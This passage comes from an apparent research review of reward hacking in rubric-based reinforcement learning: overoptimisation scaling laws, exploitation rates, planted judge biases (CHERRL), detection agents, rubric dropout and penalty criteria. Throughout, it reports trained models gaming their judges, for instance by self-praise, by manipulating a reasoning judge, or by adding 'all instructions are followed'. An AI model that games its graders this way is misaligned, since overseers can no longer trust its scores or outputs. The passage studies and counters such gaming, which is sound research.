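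Over about fifty rounds of optimisation, these checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of those had passed the format checks and been approved by a language model that reviewed the text, but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Zhou and Cheng also found that the final prompts did worse when a judge chose among rewrites by reading them than when the choice was based on scores from running them. The average difference was 1.5 points, although the judge's choices did better on one of the five datasets.

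The reserved test cases gave much weaker protection. Most suites had fewer than 20 cases, so they reserved none, and all but one of the larger suites reserved only four to eight. In the largest suite, with 19 reserved cases, the test score rose by 10.5 points while the training score rose by 11.1. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim about new cases, but a rise of 10.5 points is just two cases out of 19.

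### What held-out tasks miss

Held-out tasks expose memorised answers and lucky choices, but they don't expose a wording exploit that also works on new tasks. Even thousands of held-out cases wouldn't have revealed the one Wahi found as long as the same judge graded the explanations. Wahi detected it with a separate measure of whether the agent found the right faults.

In the study by Lumer and colleagues, testing on 500 held-out tasks rules out memorisation and lucky selection as explanations for the gain of 0.079. The agent may still have learned to write claims that a lenient judge accepts more easily. When judging whether a source supported a claim, the judge's most common mistake was to accept a source that was merely on topic. A new writing style could exploit that mistake, which would raise the score on all 500 tasks.

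To check the rise in supported citations from 53% to 62%, people would have to grade citations from both the original and the winning prompt. They would need about 420 citations from each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size, and more if citations in the same report tend to be right or wrong together.

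## Training runs checked by a second set of judges

Researchers can also check a model during training by having a second, independent set of judges grade its outputs at intervals. They look for the point where the training judge's score keeps rising but the second set's score stalls or falls. In the main studies the second judges are models, not people, so the results depend on how reliable those judges are.

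### A reward model in place of people

The standard experiment comes from OpenAI. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to measure what happens when training pushes a policy too far towards an imperfect score. Human labels would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of people. A reward model is a language model that has learned to give an answer a single number, without a rubric. The experiment had three steps:

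1. The "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one it scored higher.
2. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict those labels.
3. The researchers trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters to raise a proxy's score, and had the gold model score the policy's answers along the way.

The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

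gain in gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the distance the policy has moved from its starting point, measured as the square root of the KL divergence between the policy's outputs and the original model's. α controls the early gains, and β controls how quickly the proxy's errors undo them. The gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, it peaks at a distance of about 4.5 with a gain of 1.8, and the gain falls to zero at a distance of 12.2. For any α and β, the gold score returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

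Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the peak came later and was higher. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but they didn't over-optimise more. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance.

Gao and colleagues also explain why random error in the proxy can't account for the fall in quality. Random error would shrink the true gain, as in the winner's curse, but wouldn't turn it into a loss. For quality to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse on the unusual answers that optimisation produces. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

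*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They also found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of labelled comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would then raise the maximum gain by only about 40%.

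In all these experiments, quality means the gold score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up therefore leaves out cases where the labels themselves differ from what people want.

### When the reference judge is fooled too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the same design with language-model judges. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the reference judge, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate its scores. Some of these training judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.

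Every judge that scored without reasoning first led to severe over-optimisation, though larger judges delayed it. Giving such a judge rubrics written by the reference judge raised its agreement with the reference (Krippendorff's alpha) to 0.90 but didn't prevent over-optimisation. A smaller judge that reasoned first agreed less with the reference (0.86), yet policies trained against it kept improving under the reference judge. Agreement on a fixed sample was therefore a poor guide to how a judge would perform in training.

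But the apparent success of the reasoning judges was misleading. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one policy trained against a reasoning judge and found that it had learned to manipulate the judge instead of answering the request. This also fooled the reference judge and gave the policy a win rate of about 90% on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. A rise in both the training judge's and the reference judge's scores is therefore only reassuring if someone also reads the outputs.

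### Two training judges and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, applied the idea to rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on 12,519 medical requests and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science requests. Each request had its own machine-generated rubric. The four main runs differed only in the subject and the training judge, which was either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong).

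The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It graded the same answers against the same rubrics but never influenced the training. To check the panel, Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
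| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |

The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, which is good evidence that they can apply a rubric. But the strong training judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so when it disagrees with the panel, there is little reason to assume the panel is right. There is more reason to trust the panel over the weak judge, which matched the experts clearly less well in both subjects.

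The experts had also graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, using different rubrics from those in the training runs. A check on a fixed sample like this one can't show how accurate the panel is on the optimised policy's answers.

### The exploitation rate

A policy can improve and exploit its judge at the same time, so a gap between two scores doesn't show how much of the latest progress is real. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore look only at criteria that the training judge has just started to credit. They compare checkpoints 25 training steps apart and calculate

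exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Suppose a policy answers the career question at two successive checkpoints, and the rubric has five positive criteria. The last column shows how many panel judges pass the newer answer.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, earlier | Training judge, now | Panel passes |
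|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers skills and savings | 5 | Met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Says how long retraining takes | 4 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |
| Gives employment figures | 3 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Suggests a cheap trial | 2 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Names a source of free advice | 1 | Not met | Not met | 0 of 3 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. The panel unanimously rejects only the one about employment figures, so the exploitation rate is 3/9, or 33%. The criterion about retraining counts as a valid credit even though two of the three panel judges reject it. If a majority were enough to reject a credit, the rate would be 7/9, or 78%. The published rates are therefore conservative estimates, provided the panel is right when it is unanimous.

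### What happened under each judge

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the rate on 300 test requests in each subject. They calculated the agreement figures below by comparing the untrained model's answers with the panel's majority verdict.

| Training judge and subject | Agreement with panel | False passes, share of all verdicts | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
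| Weak, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

It takes very little optimisation to produce the starting rate of 39%, because the untrained model met only about a quarter of the medical rubrics' weight, according to the panel. When so few criteria are truly met, a judge that wrongly passes 10% of all criteria will be wrong in more than a third of its passes. The rise from 39% to 65% is better evidence that training made things worse.

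The rate seems to have risen both because wrong credits became more common and because right ones became rarer. On the medical requests, the panel's score for the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then levelled off and slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The policy still finished well above its starting point on the panel's score, but it stopped improving there long before the training judge's score stopped rising.

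Larger policies, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, got higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Each of the main settings had only one training run, so these two runs are the closest the study comes to repeating the weak-judge result.

As a separate check on the medical runs, GPT-4.1 used HealthBench's physician-written rubrics to grade answers to 1,000 conversations at each checkpoint. GPT-4.1 was neither a training judge nor on the panel.

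| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Under the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and was lower at all five later checkpoints. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the policy lost 25% of its gain, but their scores imply about 19%. Under the strong judge, the score kept rising until step 350 and then held nearly steady.

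This is good evidence that a better judge delays the damage, but weaker evidence that it prevents it. The medical runs lasted about 475 steps. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the policies began to fool the reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, only after 700 to 1,000 steps, and the medical runs used the same model as their strong judge. The two experiments differ in many ways, so their steps aren't strictly comparable, but an exploitation rate that stays flat over a short run could still rise over a longer one.

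### Three ways a judge gives too much credit

To find out what the judges got wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 cases where the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read both sides' explanations and described the fault in one sentence, without mentioning the subject matter. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into three kinds.

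One criterion from the medical rubrics illustrates all three. It requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to haemodilution (thinner blood). The answers described here are invented.

- **Part of a compound criterion (36.0% of cases).** The answer says that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass but never mentions the thinning of the blood. The judge gives full credit for half of the requirement.
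- **Implied content (34.6%).** The answer says that a mild fall in haemoglobin is normal in pregnancy. A doctor could infer the reason from this, and the judge credits the answer as if it had stated it.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The answer says that the heart pumps more blood during pregnancy. This is true and on a related topic, but it is a different claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each category's share of the mistakes was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes reflect general limits of rubric grading and not the blind spots of one model. The categories are broad, so the stability may also partly reflect how the mistakes were sorted. Still, it suggests that these policies raised their scores by producing more answers that nearly met a criterion,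 which the judge then counted as meeting it, rather than by finding a single phrase that earned credit, as the optimised prompt did in Wahi's contract example.

In nearly all of these mistakes, the judge is too lenient. The weak judge's false passes on science criteria outnumbered its false fails by more than four to one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders used for training, concludes that rubric judges fail mostly by accepting answers they should reject. Splitting compound criteria and asking the judge to quote the passage that meets each one would target the first two kinds of mistake directly, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

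*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found similar judge errors with a different policy, Qwen3-4B. Two judges graded its answers on physician-written criteria held out of training. The first judge was from the same model family as the training judge, and the second was from another family. The share of criteria that the first judge passed and the second failed rose from 27.5% before training to about 45% afterwards in each of three runs.

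### When the rubric leaves things out

Training against a judge that applied every criterion perfectly could still make a model worse, because the criteria may not cover everything that makes an answer good. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the original and trained models, both with the rubric and without it. Without the rubric, the panel scored each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall, and the researchers averaged the scores across both orders of presentation.

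A panel of three models compared the original model with the one trained in the medical run with the strong judge, where judge error should matter least. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of 500 requests. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. When ties are excluded, the majority vote favoured the trained model 86% of the time with the rubric and the original 82% of the time without it.

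The table shows how the rubric-free scores changed with training, on the study's own medical requests and on HealthBench.

| Quality | Medical requests | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The trained model's answers covered more material but were worse in nearly every other respect. On the medical requests, they also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. On HealthBench, the pattern was the same but much weaker. The rubric-free judges preferred the original model in only 57% of the conversations where both comparisons had a clear winner.

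Using a stronger judge in training reduced the loss of quality but did not prevent it. GPT-5.4's scores for overall quality fell by 2.26 points in the medical run with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

The rubrics are a likely explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something in the answer, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a safety warning. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or avoiding a fault. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share met for safety warnings rose the most of any category, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Criteria for safety warnings are among the easiest to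 meet, because the same advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer.

Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. Longer rubrics don't necessarily solve this, because extra criteria only help if they concern the fault in question. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted false statements into medical answers and tested whether rubric scores could be used to distinguish the altered answers from the originals. On HealthBench, more criteria helped at first, but the benefit soon levelled off.

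### Missing criteria or the way they add up

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. When a policy met more inclusion criteria on a given request, its answer also tended to be longer (r = 0.53) and to contain more false claims (r = 0.20). Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the rubrics to see whether the problem went away, but they name this as the natural next step. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which plants known biases in judges, argues that earlier work also did not examine what causes the judges' own errors.

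*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did change the reward. On HealthBench, it measured coverage, the ordinary score on criteria written for each conversation, and appropriateness, the score on the physicians' consensus criteria. Training on a weighted sum of medical criteria raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. These are averages over three runs, whose appropriateness scores ranged from 24.3 to 28.4, so the drop was not due to one unusual run.

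The researchers attribute the drop in appropriateness to the weighted sum, which lets a reply that misses the one urgent decision earn the points back with easy extras. When they kept every criterion word for word but gave credit only for groups of criteria that the answer met in full, appropriateness recovered to 34.9. When the judge read the whole list and gave one overall score, it recovered to 36.7. This fits the earlier finding by Gunjal and colleagues that training on an overall score produced better models. Limiting the length of the answers left appropriateness almost unchanged, at 27.1.

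This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't rule out missing criteria as a cause. Adding one criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking raised appropriateness to 34.2, nearly as much as regrouping did. None of these changes brought appropriateness close to the untrained model's 54.1. Both the rubric's criteria and the way its points add up seem to matter.

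### Whether to trust judges without a rubric

The argument that the rubric is incomplete depends on trusting the judges' preferences without a rubric more than the same models' preferences with one. The check against human experts doesn't settle whether that trust is justified, because it covered only verdicts on single criteria. Nobody compared the panel's overall preferences with doctors' preferences.

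The instructions also favoured the original model. They told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score answers by the number of false claims. One or two errors earned a 5, and five or more earned a 1. An answer nearly three times as long will usually contain more errors even if the same share of its claims are false. In the correlational analysis, answers that met more inclusion criteria had more false claims but not a higher error rate. The fall in factual correctness may therefore partly reflect longer answers rather than less reliable ones. More false statements are still bad for a patient, but so is missing information.

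Rubric-free judges can also contradict each other. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two of them compared the untrained model with the one trained on a weighted sum. These are the shares of clear decisions that favoured the untrained model:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

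In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always preferred the trained model, while the other judge almost always preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the completeness worth the extra length. Its verdict changed when the researchers asked it to score four qualities separately, including whether the answer avoided unnecessary material. It then rated the trained model's science answers 11 points lower.

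Doctors are an imperfect standard too. In *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians chose the better of two medical answers and agreed only moderately (kappa 0.47). Language-model judges may also fail to recognise completeness, the one quality that improved. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found that language models could hardly separate complete medical answers from incomplete ones as clinicians did, with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance.

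A study of legal writing provides some support for overall comparisons. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality and asked 51 lawyers to assess them. Lawyers who compared two documents picked the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents with expert-written rubrics, the one intended to be better scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. But the documents intended to be better were also longer, and Yang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' preference beyond chance was associated with length.

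That bias towards longer answers can't explain the result in medicine, where the rubric-free judges preferred the shorter answers. All three panel members also preferred the original model when their scores were counted separately, by 68% to 73%.

The rubric-free scores are therefore convincing evidence that training made the medical answers longer and less focused in ways the rubric didn't penalise. They are weaker evidence that patients would be worse off with the trained model. Testing that would require a blind comparison by physicians, ideally one that counts false and missing information separately.

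### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Checking every criterion with three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. It measures how differently the policy writes with and without the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy answers every test request ten times with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then work out how probable the policy finds each of those answers, first with the rubric in view and then with only the request. For each answer they take the average log-probability per token, and the gap is

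gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative, because the answers fit the instructions they were generated from. Suppose the averages are −0.80 without the rubric and −0.50 with it, a gap of −0.30. If later training raises the average without the rubric to −0.60 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.10. The policy now tends to write much the same way without the rubric as with it.

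The measure makes sense only if the answers written with the rubric are good throughout training, as they were here. When the model could see the rubric for the medical requests, the panel scored it 0.75 before training and between 0.79 and 0.83 at later checkpoints in the run with the weak judge. Without the rubric, the policy in that run never scored above 0.38. The small model could already meet most criteria when it was given them, so much of the training consisted of learning to guess the criteria.

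In all four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two quantities that both rise for most of a run will correlate highly anyway, so the timing of the peaks is more informative. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score always peaked at or near the end, so under the weak judges it could not be used to decide when to stop training.

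For the three sizes of policy trained with the weak medical judge, stopping at the gap's best point would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score on a scale of 0 to 100. Following the training judge's score to the end would have lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points. The gap works well as a stopping signal here, but the loss it avoids is small. It would be more useful in a longer run, where quality could fall further.

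*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another warning sign, which appeared when a model repeatedly helped write the rubrics for its own next round of training. A measure of how polarised the rewards had become gave warning one round before performance collapsed.

The self-internalisation gap can't show that a rubric is incomplete, because it uses the answers written with the rubric as the target. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the final checkpoint, even though by then the rubric-free judges preferred the original model on most requests.

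## Experiments with planted judge biases and altered rewards

When the training judge's score keeps rising while the reference judge's score falls, the two curves don't show which judge bias the policy has exploited. A judge may favour long answers, a confident tone and tidy headings, and answers may become longer, more confident and tidier together during training. It is also hard to tell when the exploitation began, because nobody knows the true quality of the answers at each step. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* solves both problems by planting a known bias in the judge. Its test environment, CHERRL, released in June 2026, records how much of each score comes from the planted bias.

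### Planting a bias

CHERRL has two judges, both based on the open model Qwen3.5-27B. One grades the answer against the rubric in the usual way, which gives the clean score. The other only checks whether the answer has a chosen feature. The policy trains on the sum:

training score = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. Clean scores run from 0 to 1, so the bonus is large. A mediocre reply to the career question, with a clean score of 0.5, would get 1.0 with the feature, more than an excellent reply that scores 0.9 without it.

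The researchers tested four features: favoured words (such as "empower"), blessing phrases, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed format such as a three-part structure. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and VerInstruct, a dataset of detailed instructions, with one planted feature per run. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the training score kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell.

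The two exceptions were blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench. The researchers suggest these features are too rare in those settings. That fits how GRPO works, because it can't reinforce a feature that none of the sampled answers contains.

They dated the onset to when two conditions held at the same time. The average gap between the training score and the clean score had to reach a threshold of 0.08 to 0.12, meaning that 16% to 24% of answers were earning the bonus, and the feature had to appear in a minimum of 15% to 30% of the highest-scoring answers. They tried twelve combinations of these thresholds and used the most common date. In four of the runs, all twelve dates fell within 14 steps of each other, but for the fixed format they ranged from step 301 to 443.

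The clean score still comes from a model, so it reflects whatever biases Qwen3.5-27B already has. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps with the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. With a difference of that size, the clean score can be used to detect a large decline but not a small one.

### Which biases the policy exploits first

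The onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. The researchers explain the differences with an odds ratio, which measures whether the feature tends to appear in good answers or poor ones early in training:

odds ratio = (odds of the feature in good answers) ÷ (odds of the feature in poor answers)

Here, a good answer is one with a clean score above 0.5. Suppose 20 of 100 good answers to the career question contain self-praise, and so do 30 of 100 poor ones. The odds of self-praise are 20/80 = 0.25 for good answers and 30/70 ≈ 0.43 for poor ones, so the odds ratio is about 0.58. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups.

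| Dataset | Planted feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio, first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Favoured words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Favoured words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Ordinary training makes a feature more common as a side effect if the feature often accompanies good answers, and the bonus speeds this up. The clean score counteracts the bonus when the feature mostly accompanies poor answers.

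Within each dataset, a higher odds ratio always went with an earlier onset. If the two were unrelated, this would happen in both datasets about 3% of the time. But the middle of the ranking depends on the measurement window. Over the first 30 steps instead of 60, the odds ratio for the fixed format on VerInstruct rises to 1.01 and the one for favoured words on HealthBench falls to 0.78, even though the favoured words spread 210 steps earlier than the fixed format. The 60-step window also ends just before the earliest onset, so the blessing phrases in that run may already have been spreading while the answers improved, which would itself raise the odds ratio. The late onset of self-praise is the most convincing part of the result.

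The onset also comes earlier with a larger bonus. For favoured words on HealthBench, it came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

### How quickly a shortcut spreads

Most shortcuts spread quickly once models began exploiting them. On HealthBench, the share of answers using the favoured words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. But the fixed format on VerInstruct took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference.

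The researchers think the format is hard for a small model to produce. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it succeeded in 100% of trials for favoured words, 99% for blessing phrases and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for the format. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single slow run. VerInstruct's requests also have their own constraints, which a fixed three-part structure might often break, and that would also slow the format's spread.

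### Damage to the trained models

The researchers then tested the trained models on HealthBench or on IFBench, a test of following instructions.

| Judge used in training | HealthBench score (trained on HealthBench) | IFBench score (trained on VerInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| No planted bias | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Favoured words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Blessing phrases | 43.2 | – |
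| Fixed format | – | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

On both datasets, self-praise was the last bias the model exploited and the one that did the most damage. A run that looks healthy for 400 steps may therefore still end with the worst outcome.

Some benchmarks did not show the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares pairs of answers, the VerInstruct model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, while the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge rewards some of the same features.

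### Finding the onset from training logs

Because the onsets of exploitation are known, CHERRL can also test tools for detecting it. The researchers built an agent that reads a run's logs. These contain the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean score or the bonus. The agent compares early and late answers, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often it appears at different steps and narrows down when it starts to become more frequent.

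Across the six exploited runs, the best version of the agent missed the reference onset by 20 steps on average. Most of this error came from the fixed format, where the onset is vague. In four runs, the agent's estimate fell inside the range given by the twelve threshold combinations, and in the other two it was five or six steps too early. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also found exploitation in every run, but its average error was 33 to 70 steps, depending on the model it used. A simpler monitor that read a few answers at 16 fixed steps missed the exploitation in half the runs, even when it was given the scores.

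These results are promising, at a cost of about five cents per run, but they don't measure false alarms, because every test run contained exploitation. The two unexploited runs could have served as controls. The researchers had also tried an early version of the agent on one of the six runs during development, which compared only the first and last steps and put the onset at step 631 instead of 116. A planted bias is also probably easier to find than a natural one because it leaves a single repeated pattern in the text.

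### Scoring a random part of the rubric

If a policy exploits a rubric because the same criteria earn points at every step, changing the criteria might slow it down. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, published in August, do this by ignoring a random share of each rubric, usually 30% or 50%, at each training step:

training score = (weight of the kept criteria that the answer meets) ÷ (weight of all kept criteria)

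At least three criteria always remain, and tests use the full rubric. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method requires no extra judge calls.

All the answers to a prompt must be scored on the same subset of criteria. Suppose two identical replies to the career question consider the person's skills (weight 5), say how long retraining takes (4) and suggest a cheap trial (2), but give no employment figures (3) and name no source of free advice (1). Scored on the first three criteria, a reply gets 11/11, or 1.0. Scored on the trial, the figures and the advice, it gets 2/6, or 0.33. If each reply had its own subset, GRPO would reinforce one and discourage the other only because they were scored on different criteria.

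On average, dropping criteria doesn't change which answers are ahead of their group, but it makes some leads less reliable. Suppose one answer leads by six points because of a single criterion worth six, and another leads by six because of six criteria worth one each. With half the criteria dropped, both lead by three points on average. But the first answer's lead is either six or zero, so its standard deviation is 3, while the second's is only about 1.2. Training should therefore favour broad improvements over tricks that satisfy one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as a proven mechanism.

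Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. One medical rubric has three criteria that reward saying that a common elbow injury in toddlers becomes rare after age five. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Otherwise, at least one still rewards the same sentence. A second version, block dropout, groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time.

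### Slower decline, but no higher peak

The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the reference judge, used every 20 steps, was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The policies trained on medical or science prompts and were tested on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, or on ResearchQA, a set of research questions.

In the untreated medical run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same test answers rose to 72%. In science, the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. By then the untreated model's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit.

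The table gives the reference scores. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Subject and model size | Peak, untreated | Peak, 50% dropped | Late, untreated | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical, 4B | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical, 1.7B | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
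| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains late in training reach 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Eleven of the twelve comparisons favour dropout and one is a tie, so it probably does help at that stage. The size of the medical gain is much less certain. The 3-point gain comes from the 4B model, the only setting that Yang and colleagues ran twice. The second run scored 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout, so two runs of the same method differed by as much as the largest medical gain.

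The evidence for block dropout has the same problem. Block dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six settings, but each method was run twice on the medical 4B model, and the 2.8 comes from the later pair of runs. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout won by 1.1 points.

The peak scores barely differ, so the method mainly slows the decline. In every row of the table, the untreated model scores higher at its peak than either dropout model does late in training. For the 8B science model, the difference is ten points. Stopping early would therefore have worked better than continuing to train with dropout. The peaks are slightly overstated because each is the best of about 30 noisy measurements, but that can't explain a ten-point difference.

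Stopping early requires knowing when the peak has passed. A reference judge can show this, and although Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, a team would only need it for occasional checks. Dropout is most useful for a team that can't afford those checks or might stop too late. Stopping early also helps when using dropout, because the dropout runs declined too. The 8B science run with half the criteria dropped lost 16 points after its peak.

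Dropout probably can't fix every kind of bias. It can disrupt a template that satisfies one particular criterion, but CHERRL's bonus applies to the whole answer, whichever criteria count. If self-praise makes a judge more lenient on every criterion, it will raise the score on any subset of them.

### Criteria that penalise known tricks

Rubrics can also penalise self-praise more directly. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions and noticed early on that it was adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. They added two criteria to every rubric. One required the response to be clean, without oddities such as long self-evaluation, and the other required it to be complete, with no cut-off final sentence. An answer that failed either of these, or any other criterion, received a reward of zero.

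He and colleagues write that this fully solved the problem, but their evidence is qualitative. In their example, a teacher asks for five jokes about numbers. The model trained with the extra criteria writes five jokes. The model trained without them adds a note after each joke explaining which requirements it meets, then revises one joke and repeats the whole set until the text breaks off. The example shows the behaviour the criteria are meant to prevent, but He and colleagues do not report how often it occurred in either model.

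The all-or-nothing reward has better support. It led to a score of 58.1 on the paper's benchmark, compared with 53.6 when the reward was the share of criteria met. The benchmark favours the all-or-nothing reward because it also counts only answers that meet every criterion. Still, the result agrees with *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which found that giving credit only for complete groups of criteria undid part of the damage from a weighted sum.

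Mahmoud and colleagues found that ordinary rubrics mostly reward responses for including things, so it makes sense to add penalty criteria. However, someone has to know about a trick before they can write a penalty for it. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty criteria before training starts, and presents this as a complement to methods that act during training, such as dropout.

### Rubrics that change during training

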